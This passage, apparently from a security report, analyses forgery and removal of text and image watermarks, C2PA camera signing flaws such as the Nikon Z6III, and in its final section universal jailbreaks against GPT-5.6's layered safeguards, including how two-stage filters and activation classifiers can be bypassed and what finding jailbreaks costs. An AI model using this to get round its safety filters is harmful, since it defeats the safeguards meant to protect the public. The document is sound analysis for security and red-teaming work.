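But making the list depend on more of the previous tokens makes the watermark easier to erase. Suppose a paraphrase leaves each token unchanged with a probability of 80%. With a fixed list, 80% of the tokens still count as evidence. If the list depends on the previous token, a token counts only if it and the one before it both survive, which happens 0.8² = 64% of the time. If the list depends on the previous four tokens, all five have to survive, which happens only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time.

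Carmona and colleagues measured both weaknesses in nine designs. They set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a forger who has learned nothing should succeed about 5% of the time. For erasure, they measured how much of each detector's advantage over guessing disappeared under the most damaging edit. The table gives six of their results for a small open model.

| Watermark | What selects the favoured words | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
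|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, the list is fixed | 100% | 15% |
| KGW-1 (green list) | Previous token | 94% | 37% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |
| SynthID-Text | Previous four tokens | 6% | 66% |
| DiPmark | Several previous tokens | 9% | 91% |
| KGW-4 (green list) | Previous four tokens | 5% | 93% |

SynthID-Text and the two designs below it resist forgery almost completely, while the fixed list survives editing but offers no protection against forgery. KeyedLex, which Carmona and colleagues proposed, has only four lists. Its detector tries all four on every sentence, so it doesn't matter much if a paraphrase hides which list the model used. KeyedLex did worse on a second, larger model, at 56% and 60%. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID-Text as Google published it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public.

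Shen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a scheme where a single token, chosen with the help of the key from a window of preceding tokens, determines the green list. They had ChatGPT paraphrase marked texts and set the detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected 73.5% of the paraphrases with a window of 4 tokens, 49.5% with 8, and 32.4% with 32. Longer windows made forgery much harder. They then changed the scheme so that several tokens in the window could each lead the detector to the right list, which raised detection to 80.3% for 4 tokens and 53.4% for 32 without making forgery easier. Their full design, SEEK, builds on this change and repairs the resulting loss of text quality.

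The $50 forgery targeted a scheme of this kind with a short window. Because one token determines the list, the scheme has only about as many lists as there are tokens in the vocabulary, however long the window is. Window length is therefore a poor guide to a watermark's security unless you also know how the scheme combines the tokens.

SynthID-Text's balance seems right for a provider that cares most about avoiding false accusations. Paraphrasing erases most of the watermark, but failing to detect an AI-generated text does less harm than a convincing forgery.

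### What many keys cost

A provider can divide its output into compartments with different keys, for example one for each product or each month. The compartment a text came from is usually unknown, so the detector has to try every key, and each key it tries adds another chance of a false alarm.

If the provider accepts a total false-alarm rate of one in a million, the threshold with a single key is z = 4.75. With 1,000 keys, each key is allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(1/1,000), or about one in a billion, which raises the threshold to z = 6.0. The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so the text must be (6.0/4.75)², or about 1.6, times as long to reach the higher threshold.

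For the text with 55% green words, the average score reaches the one-key threshold of 4.75 after 47 words and the 1,000-key threshold of 6.0 after 75, so the additional keys require only 28 more words. The same percentage increase matters more for weakly marked text, such as code. If only 30% of the tokens are green, where chance predicts 25%, the detector needs about 1,700 tokens with one key and 2,700 with 1,000. A million keys would raise the threshold only to about 7.0 and require 2.2 times as much text as a single key.

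Splitting the keys protects against a leak from one of the servers that write text, provided each server holds only its own key. A break-in at the detector would still expose all 1,000 keys, because the detector has to hold every one.

A separate key for each customer would also reveal whose account produced a text, because detection would show which key matched. Anthropic would then have to drop its promise that its watermark carries no information about users.

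### A random key for each response

As early as 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested using several keys to make the rule harder to work out. They noted that choosing a new key for every token weakens the mark. With five keys and green lists that each contain a quarter of the vocabulary, 76% of the words in ordinary text are green under at least one key, so marked text hardly stands out. Switching keys every 100 to 200 tokens avoids most of this problem.

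*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that switches keys only between responses. The provider picks one key at random from a small set for each response and doesn't reveal which. The detector tries all of them and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one matches. Someone who learns to imitate the watermark from a collection of responses picks up a mixture of the keys, so their forgeries tend to match several keys or none.

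If a forgery matches each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that it matches exactly one is r·p·(1 − p)^(r−1). The forger does best when p = 1/r. With four keys, the forger's best chance is 42%, no matter how many responses they have collected. Adding more keys barely improves this guarantee, because the best chance never falls below about 37%.

The measured results were better than the guarantee. Aremu and colleagues tested forgeries of harmful text on four green-list schemes. Between 64% and 87% of attempts succeeded with one key, and between 15% and 26% with four. The success rate of another kind of imitation fell from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another. Much of the reduction comes from requiring exactly one match. In a test with a larger model, four keys cut the forgery success rate from 75% to 51% when the detector accepted any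 match, and to 21% when it required exactly one. The detector missed 3% of genuine texts with four keys and none with one.

The guarantee fails if an attacker can tell which responses share a key. When the researchers told attackers this for some responses, forgery success rose to as much as 65%. Attackers who had to work it out themselves reached 62% against a fixed list and 45% against a list that depends on context. The defence therefore works best on a watermark that is already hard to learn.

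A match with two or more keys suggests that somebody is trying to forge the mark. With a single key, a failed forgery looks like any unmarked text. But text that a user pastes together from parts of several genuine answers can also match two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend human review instead of an accusation.

None of this helps against theft. A thief with one of the four keys can write text that matches only that key, and the detector will accept it. The provider can stop accepting the stolen key, but it would then no longer recognise the quarter of its genuine texts that were marked with it.

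*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, describes a similar design, in which the watermark draws one hidden set of keys for each request. Mistral says the purpose is to vary the model's answers, because with a single key the model tends to give the same answer when people repeat a question. The company tried up to 64 sets and reports that the detector catches 91–95% of 256-token responses with a target of one false alarm in 1,000. Checking text against many keys therefore seems practical for a commercial service.

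### Why rotation protects only new text

When a provider rotates its watermark key, text already in circulation keeps its old mark, the same problem the film studios had with their old discs. To recognise that text, the provider has to keep every retired key and go on testing for it. A provider that changes its key every week for ten years ends up with 520 keys and, at a total false-alarm rate of one in a million, needs about 54% more text to detect a mark than it would with a single key.

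Retired keys also remain worth stealing. Suppose a thief obtains the March key in December. He can write a text, mark it with that key and present it as something the model wrote in March. The detector can't tell the difference, because the mark shows which key the writer used but not when. Rotation normally limits how long a stolen key works, but a retired key works for as long as the detector accepts it.

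The provider can stop accepting the March key, but then it can no longer recognise the genuine texts from March. Or it can accept the key only for texts that can be shown to have existed before the theft, for example because a web archive has a copy. This requires knowing when the theft happened, and a thief who copies a key may leave no trace. A record of everything the model has written would let the provider tell genuine texts from forged ones, because a forged text would not be in it. But Dathathri and colleagues point out that such a record raises privacy concerns, since the provider would have to store every conversation.

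Rotation may be more useful against attackers who learn the rule from outputs, because each new key makes them start again. In one of Aremu and colleagues' tests against a single key, forgery succeeded 9% of the time with 100 collected responses and 79% of the time with 10,000. The provider would have to change the key before any attacker had enough responses, and Aremu and colleagues found no clear way to choose that number. A weekly change would probably be too slow, since a paying customer can easily collect 10,000 responses in a few days.

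Each new key also has to reach every detector. If schools, publishers and social networks run their own detectors, the provider has to send each of them the key in secret, and a detector that misses an update will classify text marked with the new key as human-written. Every recipient can also use the key to forge the watermark.

The providers have so far kept control of detection. OpenAI is giving access to approved researchers and specialist organisations first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* and 樊. In August, Anthropic promised a detection service that people can query without seeing the key. Such a service still carries some risk, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that the provider has to watch for users who submit many small variations of the same text.

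This makes it harder to meet some of the EU's aims. The criteria for watermarks in a study that the European Commission (2026) published in May include how hard they are to forge, how easily outsiders can check them, and whether one detector could work for every provider. If that detector held every provider's secret key, a single break-in would let attackers forge every provider's watermark. A shared website that passed each text to the providers' own detectors would avoid this, but the providers would then see every text that anyone checked.

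### Public-key watermarks

A public-key watermark lets people detect the mark without being able to forge it. The provider makes the mark with a private key and publishes a second key that can only check it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also allow for publishing the rule of a green-list watermark, but then anyone who can detect the mark can also forge it.

Cryptographers have built such a scheme using digital signatures. The model writes a passage as usual. The provider's server computes a short fingerprint of the passage and signs it with the private key, which produces a string of ones and zeros. The model then hides this string in the text that follows. For each bit, it drafts a few words, computes a one-bit fingerprint of them, and redrafts until the fingerprint matches the bit, which takes two attempts on average. A detector reads the bits from the text and uses the public key to check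 that the signature fits the first passage. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

Schools and publishers could run this detector, and a thief who broke into one would find nothing to help him forge the mark. The provider could rotate keys more easily, because it could publish each new one openly. The signature would also expose the inserted "not", since any change to the signed passage alters its fingerprint.

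The same property makes the mark fragile, because even an honest correction to the signed passage destroys it. The text also has to be long enough to hold the whole signature. If a signature has 384 bits and the model can hide one bit in every four words, the signature takes up 1,536 words, whereas the green-list detector could reach its threshold after 47. Passages that leave the model little choice of words make this worse, so the scheme adds error-correcting codes, which take up more space. Anyone can run the detector, so someone who wants to erase the mark can keep editing until it disappears.

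A public-key watermark still depends on a single secret, the private key. The provider's servers need it to sign every response, so the provider can't keep it offline. A thief who obtained the key could forge text that detectors everywhere would accept until they received notice that the provider had revoked it. The thief could also backdate the forgeries, as with a stolen green-list key.

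## Image watermarks and camera signing keys

A company can mark an image with a watermark or with a signed record of where the image came from. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is hidden in the pixels and survives copying, but only someone with the right detector can read it. C2PA, a standard that several camera makers and AI companies use, relies on signed records. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but a screenshot of the image won't include the record.

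### How SynthID marks an image

Google adds its image watermark to a finished picture, whereas its text watermark steers the choice of words. Google trained two neural networks together: an encoder that makes small changes to the pixels and a decoder that looks for them. The training favours changes that people can't see but that the decoder can still find after someone crops or compresses the image. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, reported that Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames this way.

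The encoder can also write a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the customer. The version Google offers to partners can write 136 bits. In a test with 30 kinds of everyday edits, its decoder recognised 99.98% of marked images at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The figure for the best competing watermark was 91%.

In the summer of 2026, Google's SynthID watermark helped expose a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell that spread after he went into hospital. The watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

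The secrets are mainly the two networks, the encoder and the decoder, along with any keys Google uses to write payloads. Someone with a copy of the encoder could mark any picture, and someone with the decoder could keep adjusting a picture until the decoder's output changed. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they aim to make attacks impractical for people who can only submit images and see the results.

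Google chose to use one watermark as widely as possible. If each of its models had its own, every detector would have to check for all of them. It is simpler to use a single scheme with a payload that identifies the model or customer each image came from. But unless Google protects the payload with a separate key, anyone who steals the encoder can write any payload, so a single theft compromises the watermark for every model that uses it.

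A break would be easier to repair in the decoder than in the encoder. Google can update the decoder at any time, for example to reject a known type of forgery. A new encoder wouldn't change the watermarks on images already in circulation, which Google still has to recognise. A forger could therefore keep exploiting a weakness in the old version, just as a thief can keep using a retired text key.

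Gowal and colleagues suggest a check that could still work after a break. The provider stores a fingerprint of every image it generates, which is a short description that stays similar when the image is edited. It accepts a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. A forged image would have the right watermark but no matching fingerprint. But chance matches become more common as the database grows, so the provider may have to delete old fingerprints, which would leave older images without this protection.

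### The dispute of April 2026

In April 2026, a software developer with the username Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's AI watermarking system. The developer claimed to be able to strip the mark from generated images and insert it into other pictures (Weatherbed, 2026, *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*). AI Directory reports a slightly weaker claim about removal, that the method makes the mark hard to detect in some images. The developer had no special access and worked from about 200 images made with Google's Gemini.

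In a statement to The Verge, quoted by AI Directory, Google denied that the tool could "systematically remove" the watermarks. Weatherbed's verdict was "Kind of, but not really."

The two sides' statements could both be true, because a tool can remove watermarks from some images without doing so systematically. But an attacker doesn't need a systematic tool. If a tool works on 5% of images, an attacker who can check the results needs 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average to get one usable image. Public detectors are a risk because they let attackers check results, and Gowal and colleagues mention limits on how many images a user can check per second.

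That denial also doesn't address the more serious claim, that the tool can add the watermark. Google trained the encoder to tie each watermark to the content of its image, so that nobody could copy it onto another image. To find out whether this protection works, someone would have to run the tool on ordinary photographs and count how many Google's detector then identifies as watermarked. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so it is unclear whether April's claim was a class break.

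If forgery works, it would also harm people with genuine photographs. Anyone embarrassed by a real picture could add the watermark and cite the detector's result as proof that the picture is fake. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building tools to authenticate footage about fifteen years ago, partly because people kept dismissing real footage from Syria as fabricated, even without a watermark detector to cite.

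### Does wider adoption widen a break?

OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. It added audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI also attaches C2PA records and runs a public checker, which at launch covered only OpenAI content.

In its announcement, OpenAI describes a partnership with Google but does not explain whether the two companies share an encoder, keys or a detector. The checker can recognise a SynthID mark as OpenAI's own, but that would be possible whether or not they share these. Gowal and colleagues describe an arrangement for outside companies in which all customers use the same watermarking system and the payload identifies each customer. If OpenAI has this arrangement, a thief who stole the encoder from one company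 could probably forge the other's mark too.

Using separate encoders would limit the damage from a theft, but a new method of attack might still work on all of them. Attacks on one neural network often work on similar ones, and Gowal and colleagues warn that releasing one version of SynthID openly could make the private versions easier to attack. Separate keys for each hotel also limited the damage from a theft, but not necessarily from a new method of attack.

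A partner company that marks its own images has both the original and the marked version of each. These pairs make attacks on the watermark considerably easier, and each new partner is one more place where somebody could steal them.

### How a camera signs a photo

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry group that maintains the C2PA standard. A camera that follows the standard computes a short fingerprint of the photo, which changes if anyone alters the protected part of the file. The camera puts this fingerprint in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a private key.

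Before trusting the signature, a checker must confirm that the key belongs to a real camera. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. C2PA keeps a Trust List of approved authorities, which it says every checker must recognise. The checker verifies that the fingerprint matches the photo, that the camera's key produced the signature, that an authority issued the certificate, and that the authority is on the list.

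How far a theft reaches depends on which key in the chain the thief gets.

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | What revocation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Key for a single photo | Pictures that all carry the same single-use certificate | One genuine photo |
| Key of one camera | Any number of pictures from that camera | That camera's genuine photos, or only the later ones |
| Key of a certificate authority | Certificates for any number of invented cameras | Potentially every camera the authority certified |

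A trusted service can add a signed time-stamp to each photo. If a thief copies a camera's key in June, the certificate authority can then revoke only the signatures from June onwards, and a photo from March stays valid. This doesn't work for text watermarks, because they don't show when the text was written.

Time-stamps help only if somebody knows when the theft took place and nobody can alter the time-stamps. A formal analysis of version 2.2 of the standard in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can alter an image's time-stamp, because the software that signs the image and the software that checks it do not reliably agree on the time-stamp.

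### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon's systems for signing photos have been broken twice. The security company ElcomSoft broke the earlier one, whose main weakness was Nikon's poor handling of the private key, according to Schneier on Security's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*. The second break did not involve a stolen key.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III camera its first product with C2PA signing. It intended the feature mainly for news organisations and other users whose pictures have to be trustworthy. Owners registered with the company's cloud service and loaded a certificate onto their camera.

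The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines a new shot with an earlier raw file that the user selects. The camera didn't check where the earlier file came from, and it signed the result as its own photo. In his first demonstration, Horshack got his camera to sign a picture from a second Z6III that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service.

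Horshack then had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The colours were crude because he had not finished his conversion software, but the picture was a direct digital copy of the generated image, not a photo of a screen. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* showed that an online checker accepted the signed picture.

The secret in this case was an input that worked, as with a jailbreak. The keys stayed in the cameras, and the cryptography worked as designed. Separate certificates for each camera would have limited the damage from one stolen key, but they did not help against a flaw in the firmware that all the cameras shared. Anyone with a Z6III and a certificate could use the method.

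About two weeks after confirming the flaw, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing images were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance." Honest photographers lost the proof they had paid for the camera to provide. Revoking only the later signatures would not have been safe, because the flaw had been there from the first day. Nikon also could not have owners sign their old files again, because that would repeat the flaw of signing files of uncertain origin.

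The revocation hurt honest users more reliably than it stopped forgers. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, so a forger could stay offline and keep signing pictures. The available verification tools could have rejected those pictures, but by default they did not check for revoked certificates. When Horshack made them check, they rejected his fakes. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn this check on by default, and thought Nikon had done everything it could.

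A Blu-ray disc carries revocation information to the player, which can't play the disc without that information. A photo checker has to fetch the information itself, and nothing visibly goes wrong if it doesn't. When Golaszewski and colleagues analysed the standard, they found that its revocation policies still let compliant checkers accept signatures from certificates already known to be compromised.

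The flaw probably has a simple fix. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) discussed not signing multiple exposures, and Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* suggested signing them only if the first image is already authenticated. But the service was still switched off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

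### One key for every photo

Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new key and a new certificate for each picture. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, give privacy as the reason. If a phone signs all its photos with one key, anyone can see that they came from the same phone. Someone who posts a holiday picture under her own name and a protest picture anonymously has identified herself. *Overlay oversight* (2025) reports that Nikon's credential even contained the camera's serial number.

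Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate, the phone must prove that it is genuine, that it runs an approved version of Android with a known patch level, and that the request comes from a registered camera app. This requires no user account, and Google does not record the internet address. The phone creates and stores the keys in a separate security chip. It also has a protected clock, so it can time-stamp photos without a connection as long as it stays switched on.

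A single-use key signs only one image, so an attacker gains very little by stealing one. But an attacker who controls a whole phone, or finds a flaw like Nikon's, can make the device request a fresh certificate for every fake. The privacy protection that makes a user's photos hard to link to each other then does the same for the fakes.

Suppose a phone has signed 2,000 genuine photos and an attacker uses it to sign 500 fakes. If all 2,500 share a key, finding one fake is enough to identify the key and revoke it, which invalidates the other 499 fakes but may also invalidate the genuine photos. With single-use keys, the genuine photos are safe, but somebody has to find each fake separately because nothing connects them. If Google recognised the phone, it could presumably refuse to issue it more certificates, but this would not affect the fakes already signed.

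A manufacturer could balance privacy against the damage from a stolen key by putting the same key in a batch of cameras. If a batch has 10,000 cameras, a signature narrows the photographer down only to one of 10,000 owners. But a thief who extracts the key from one camera can forge pictures from any camera in the batch, and revoking the key affects all 10,000 owners. As long as the batch shares one key, making it larger improves privacy but also increases the number of cameras affected by a single theft.

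Apple (2026) tries to avoid this choice with Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The image sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them, so a software flaw should not let someone substitute a picture from elsewhere. The phone uploads the signed data to Apple's servers, which turn it into a viewable image, and an Apple service signs that image. Outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone, but Apple can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor, according to a later part of the announcement quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026).

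In the example, Apple could therefore revoke all 500 fakes at once without revealing which photos belong together, but this would also revoke the 2,000 genuine photos if they came from the same sensor. If Apple knew when the attack began, it could spare genuine photos taken earlier, because each picture carries two time-stamps from Apple, one from before the shot and one from after it. Phones fetch a new time-stamp every 15 minutes on average.

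The drawback is that everybody depends on Apple. A thief with the key of its signing service could presumably sign any picture, whichever sensor it supposedly came from. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) also objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. This may matter less to a news agency that puts its name on its pictures anyway than to an activist. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a C2PA system that issues certificates, adds time-stamps and checks an image's history.

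The developers' second objection, which applies to every signing camera, is that somebody can photograph a screen. The camera then correctly certifies that its sensor captured the light from the screen. The first programs for copying DVDs got round the encryption in a similar way. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional. This makes the trick harder, but the check relies on a measurement that an attacker can try to fool, and it has none of the guarantees of a signature.

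### EU rules on marking

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article does not specifically cover replacing a leaked key or dealing with forged marks. A first draft of the accompanying voluntary code, published in December 2025, called for providers to combine several kinds of marking because no single kind was good enough.

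OpenAI combines C2PA's signed records with SynthID's watermarks for the same reason. If, for example, the signed record survives 40% of uploads, the watermark survives 95%, and the two fail independently, at least one survives 1 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 97% of uploads. An attacker who wants to pass off a generated image as real has to remove both.

Combining marks helps much less against forgery. Suppose a forger can fake the watermark in 20% of attempts and the signature in 1%. If a checker accepts either mark as proof, the forger succeeds in 1 − 0.80 × 0.99 = 20.8% of attempts, slightly more often than with the watermark alone. If the checker requires both, the forger succeeds in only 0.2% of attempts, but the checker recognises only 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of genuine cases. In an example from OpenAI, the developer version of its checker reports the two results separately, so the user has to decide what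 to make of an image with only one mark.

European rules may also lead more products to depend on the same watermark. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's forum, the developer of a small online game that uses text from Gemini cited European Commission guidelines that let a company building on someone else's model rely on the model provider's marking. This spares small companies from designing their own watermarks, which they would probably do badly. But if someone breaks a large provider's watermark, every product that relies on it loses its marking at the same time.

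## Universal jailbreaks and the GPT-5.6 safeguards

AI companies also build safeguards to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A universal jailbreak of these safeguards can spread like Horshack's method for the Nikon camera, because people can copy it without the skill needed to find it.

In this respect it resembles a leaked key, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, calls it a "reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work testing safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies compared it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model.

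According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards are meant to stop moderately skilled people with little money from attacking large numbers of poorly protected computers. These people are unlikely to find a universal jailbreak themselves, so they gain the most when somebody else publishes one they can reuse.

### Reach across requests, users and models

A jailbreak can spread across requests, across users and across models, and it may do well on one of these and badly on another.

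A jailbreak is universal if it works across different requests. The one that AISI found for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that the model carries out as an agent over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

A jailbreak that works for one ordinary user of a model will usually work for the others, because they share the same filters. The company can ban the first person who uses it, but that doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

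Whether a jailbreak found on one model will work on another is harder to predict, because training leaves each model with different weaknesses. But CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. An attacker can run a small open model on his own computer, where no company sees his failed attempts.

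### The layers around GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It protected them with several safeguards that act at different times.

As the first safeguard, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak. In OpenAI's tests without any filters, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous biology requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but it answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions, up from 91.7%.

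While Sol or Terra is writing an answer, small programs called activation classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each step. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate check on the content, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI applies these classifiers to higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, but not to Luna, and has to train them separately for each model because the patterns differ.

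All three models also have a two-stage filter. A fast topical classifier decides whether a message is related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the message goes to a slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model compares the content with a list of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk categories.

Using two stages saves computing time, because the reasoner reads only the messages that the first stage flags. But an attacker can succeed by fooling either stage. If the first stage recognises 95% of dangerous messages and the reasoner blocks 90% of those it sees, the filter stops 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, less than the reasoner would stop alone. OpenAI reduces this problem by running several topical classifiers and passing a message to the reasoner if any of them flags it.

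OpenAI measured the whole filter on a set of deliberately difficult examples. It caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the check on prompts caught 74.9% and the check on the model's answers caught 79.8%. If an example counts as caught when either check flags it, and the two checks made independent mistakes, the filter would have missed only 0.251 × 0.202 = 5%. It missed 19%, so the checks probably fail on many of the same examples.

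Because the three models share the two-stage filter, an input that gets past the reasoner on Luna might also get past it on Sol, although an attacker would still have to evade Sol's activation classifiers. OpenAI later applied the same safeguards to two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### Why a long attack needs a universal jailbreak

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task. A serious cyberattack takes the model dozens to hundreds of turns, and the company argues that if every turn needed a separate jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's effort would grow exponentially.

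Whether the attacker's expected effort grows exponentially depends on what happens when a jailbreak fails. Suppose an attack takes 100 turns, and each turn needs a new jailbreak that has a 90% chance of working. If a single failure ruins the attack, for example because OpenAI bans the account, the attacker's chance of getting through all 100 turns is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Each additional turn multiplies that chance by 0.9, so the expected effort grows exponentially with the number of turns.

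But if the attacker can retry a failed turn, he needs only 100/0.9, or about 111 jailbreaks. The number of jailbreaks needed is then proportional to the length of the attack. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on failed attempts having consequences as well as on good filters.

A universal jailbreak removes most of the effort in both cases, because the attacker can use the same input on every turn. If it works on 99.9% of turns, he completes about 90% (0.999^100) of his 100-turn attacks without a single failure. He also has to find the input only once, however many attacks he runs.

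This is why OpenAI concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks. It widened this focus slightly for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still prioritizes reusable attacks but also covers task-specific ones that enable an important step of a severe attack.

### The automated search

OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, an Nvidia AI chip, for about 80 years. The company then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For the model to solve a task this way, the jailbreak had to get past all the safeguards over hundreds of the model's actions.

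| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the early safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI's repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, and with blocking off, refusal training did little to stop it. The filters provided nearly all the protection, preventing the attacker from solving about 88% of the tasks he could otherwise have solved (1 − 10.0/83.0).

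A jailbreak could still be very effective on short tasks. Suppose each task takes 200 actions and one block ends the attempt. To complete 12% of the tasks, the jailbreak must get each action past the safeguards with a probability of 0.12^(1/200), or 98.9%. At that rate, it would succeed on 95% of requests that take five actions. The 10% figure is encouraging for long cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards handle dangerous questions that the model can answer in a few messages, as it might in biology.

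The 0% applies only to the one attack that OpenAI had found and patched. OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them hard to find.

### The human testers

Four private companies also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI gave them far more information than an attacker would have. They could read the safety reasoner's step-by-step reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch.

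AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It tested in rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to fix. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, with no apparent loss of the model's skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

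These times don't show how long a real attacker would need, because AISI had privileged access. It could see which layer had stopped an answer and why, while an outsider usually sees only that the answer has stopped. But AISI is one team working for a limited time, and a popular model faces many attackers for months. The results are still good evidence that the safeguards had exploitable weaknesses after each round of repairs.

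AISI also found vulnerabilities in every earlier system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report also describes real progress, with one model taking about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. In his talk, Davies said the older model took about ten minutes to break, using an attack that was already public, and the newer one took over seven hours.

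Davies credits this progress to the money and work that companies put into particular safeguards. He doesn't think models become robust just by becoming more capable. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Companies also put this effort into only some subjects. His team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests, which makes it hard to describe a model's security with a single figure.

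### What it costs to find a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI published estimates of how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity or biology. To make the estimates, the team broke known jailbreaks down into their components, built a toolkit that automatically recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under the same conditions. The estimates assume that the attacker has this toolkit.

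Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

A search that finds no jailbreak can only set a minimum for how hard a jailbreak is to find, and only for the kinds of attack it tried. For example, if 3,000 random attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. But that estimate doesn't apply to new types of attack that the tester's toolkit can't produce. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks.

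This probably explains how AISI could keep finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 when FAR.AI found none. AISI looks for new attacks, had access to the reasoner's reasoning, and reported what it found to OpenAI to be fixed. Ten hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $2,000, far below FAR.AI's minimum. FAR.AI says that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

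The prices leave out several other things that matter to an attacker:

- **Reuse.** The price is for the first discovery. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, it costs them $14 each, and people who copy it from a forum pay nothing.
- **The toolkit.** Somebody has to build it. FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has it, which makes them too low for a beginner starting from nothing, although he could find some of the components online in about 15 minutes.
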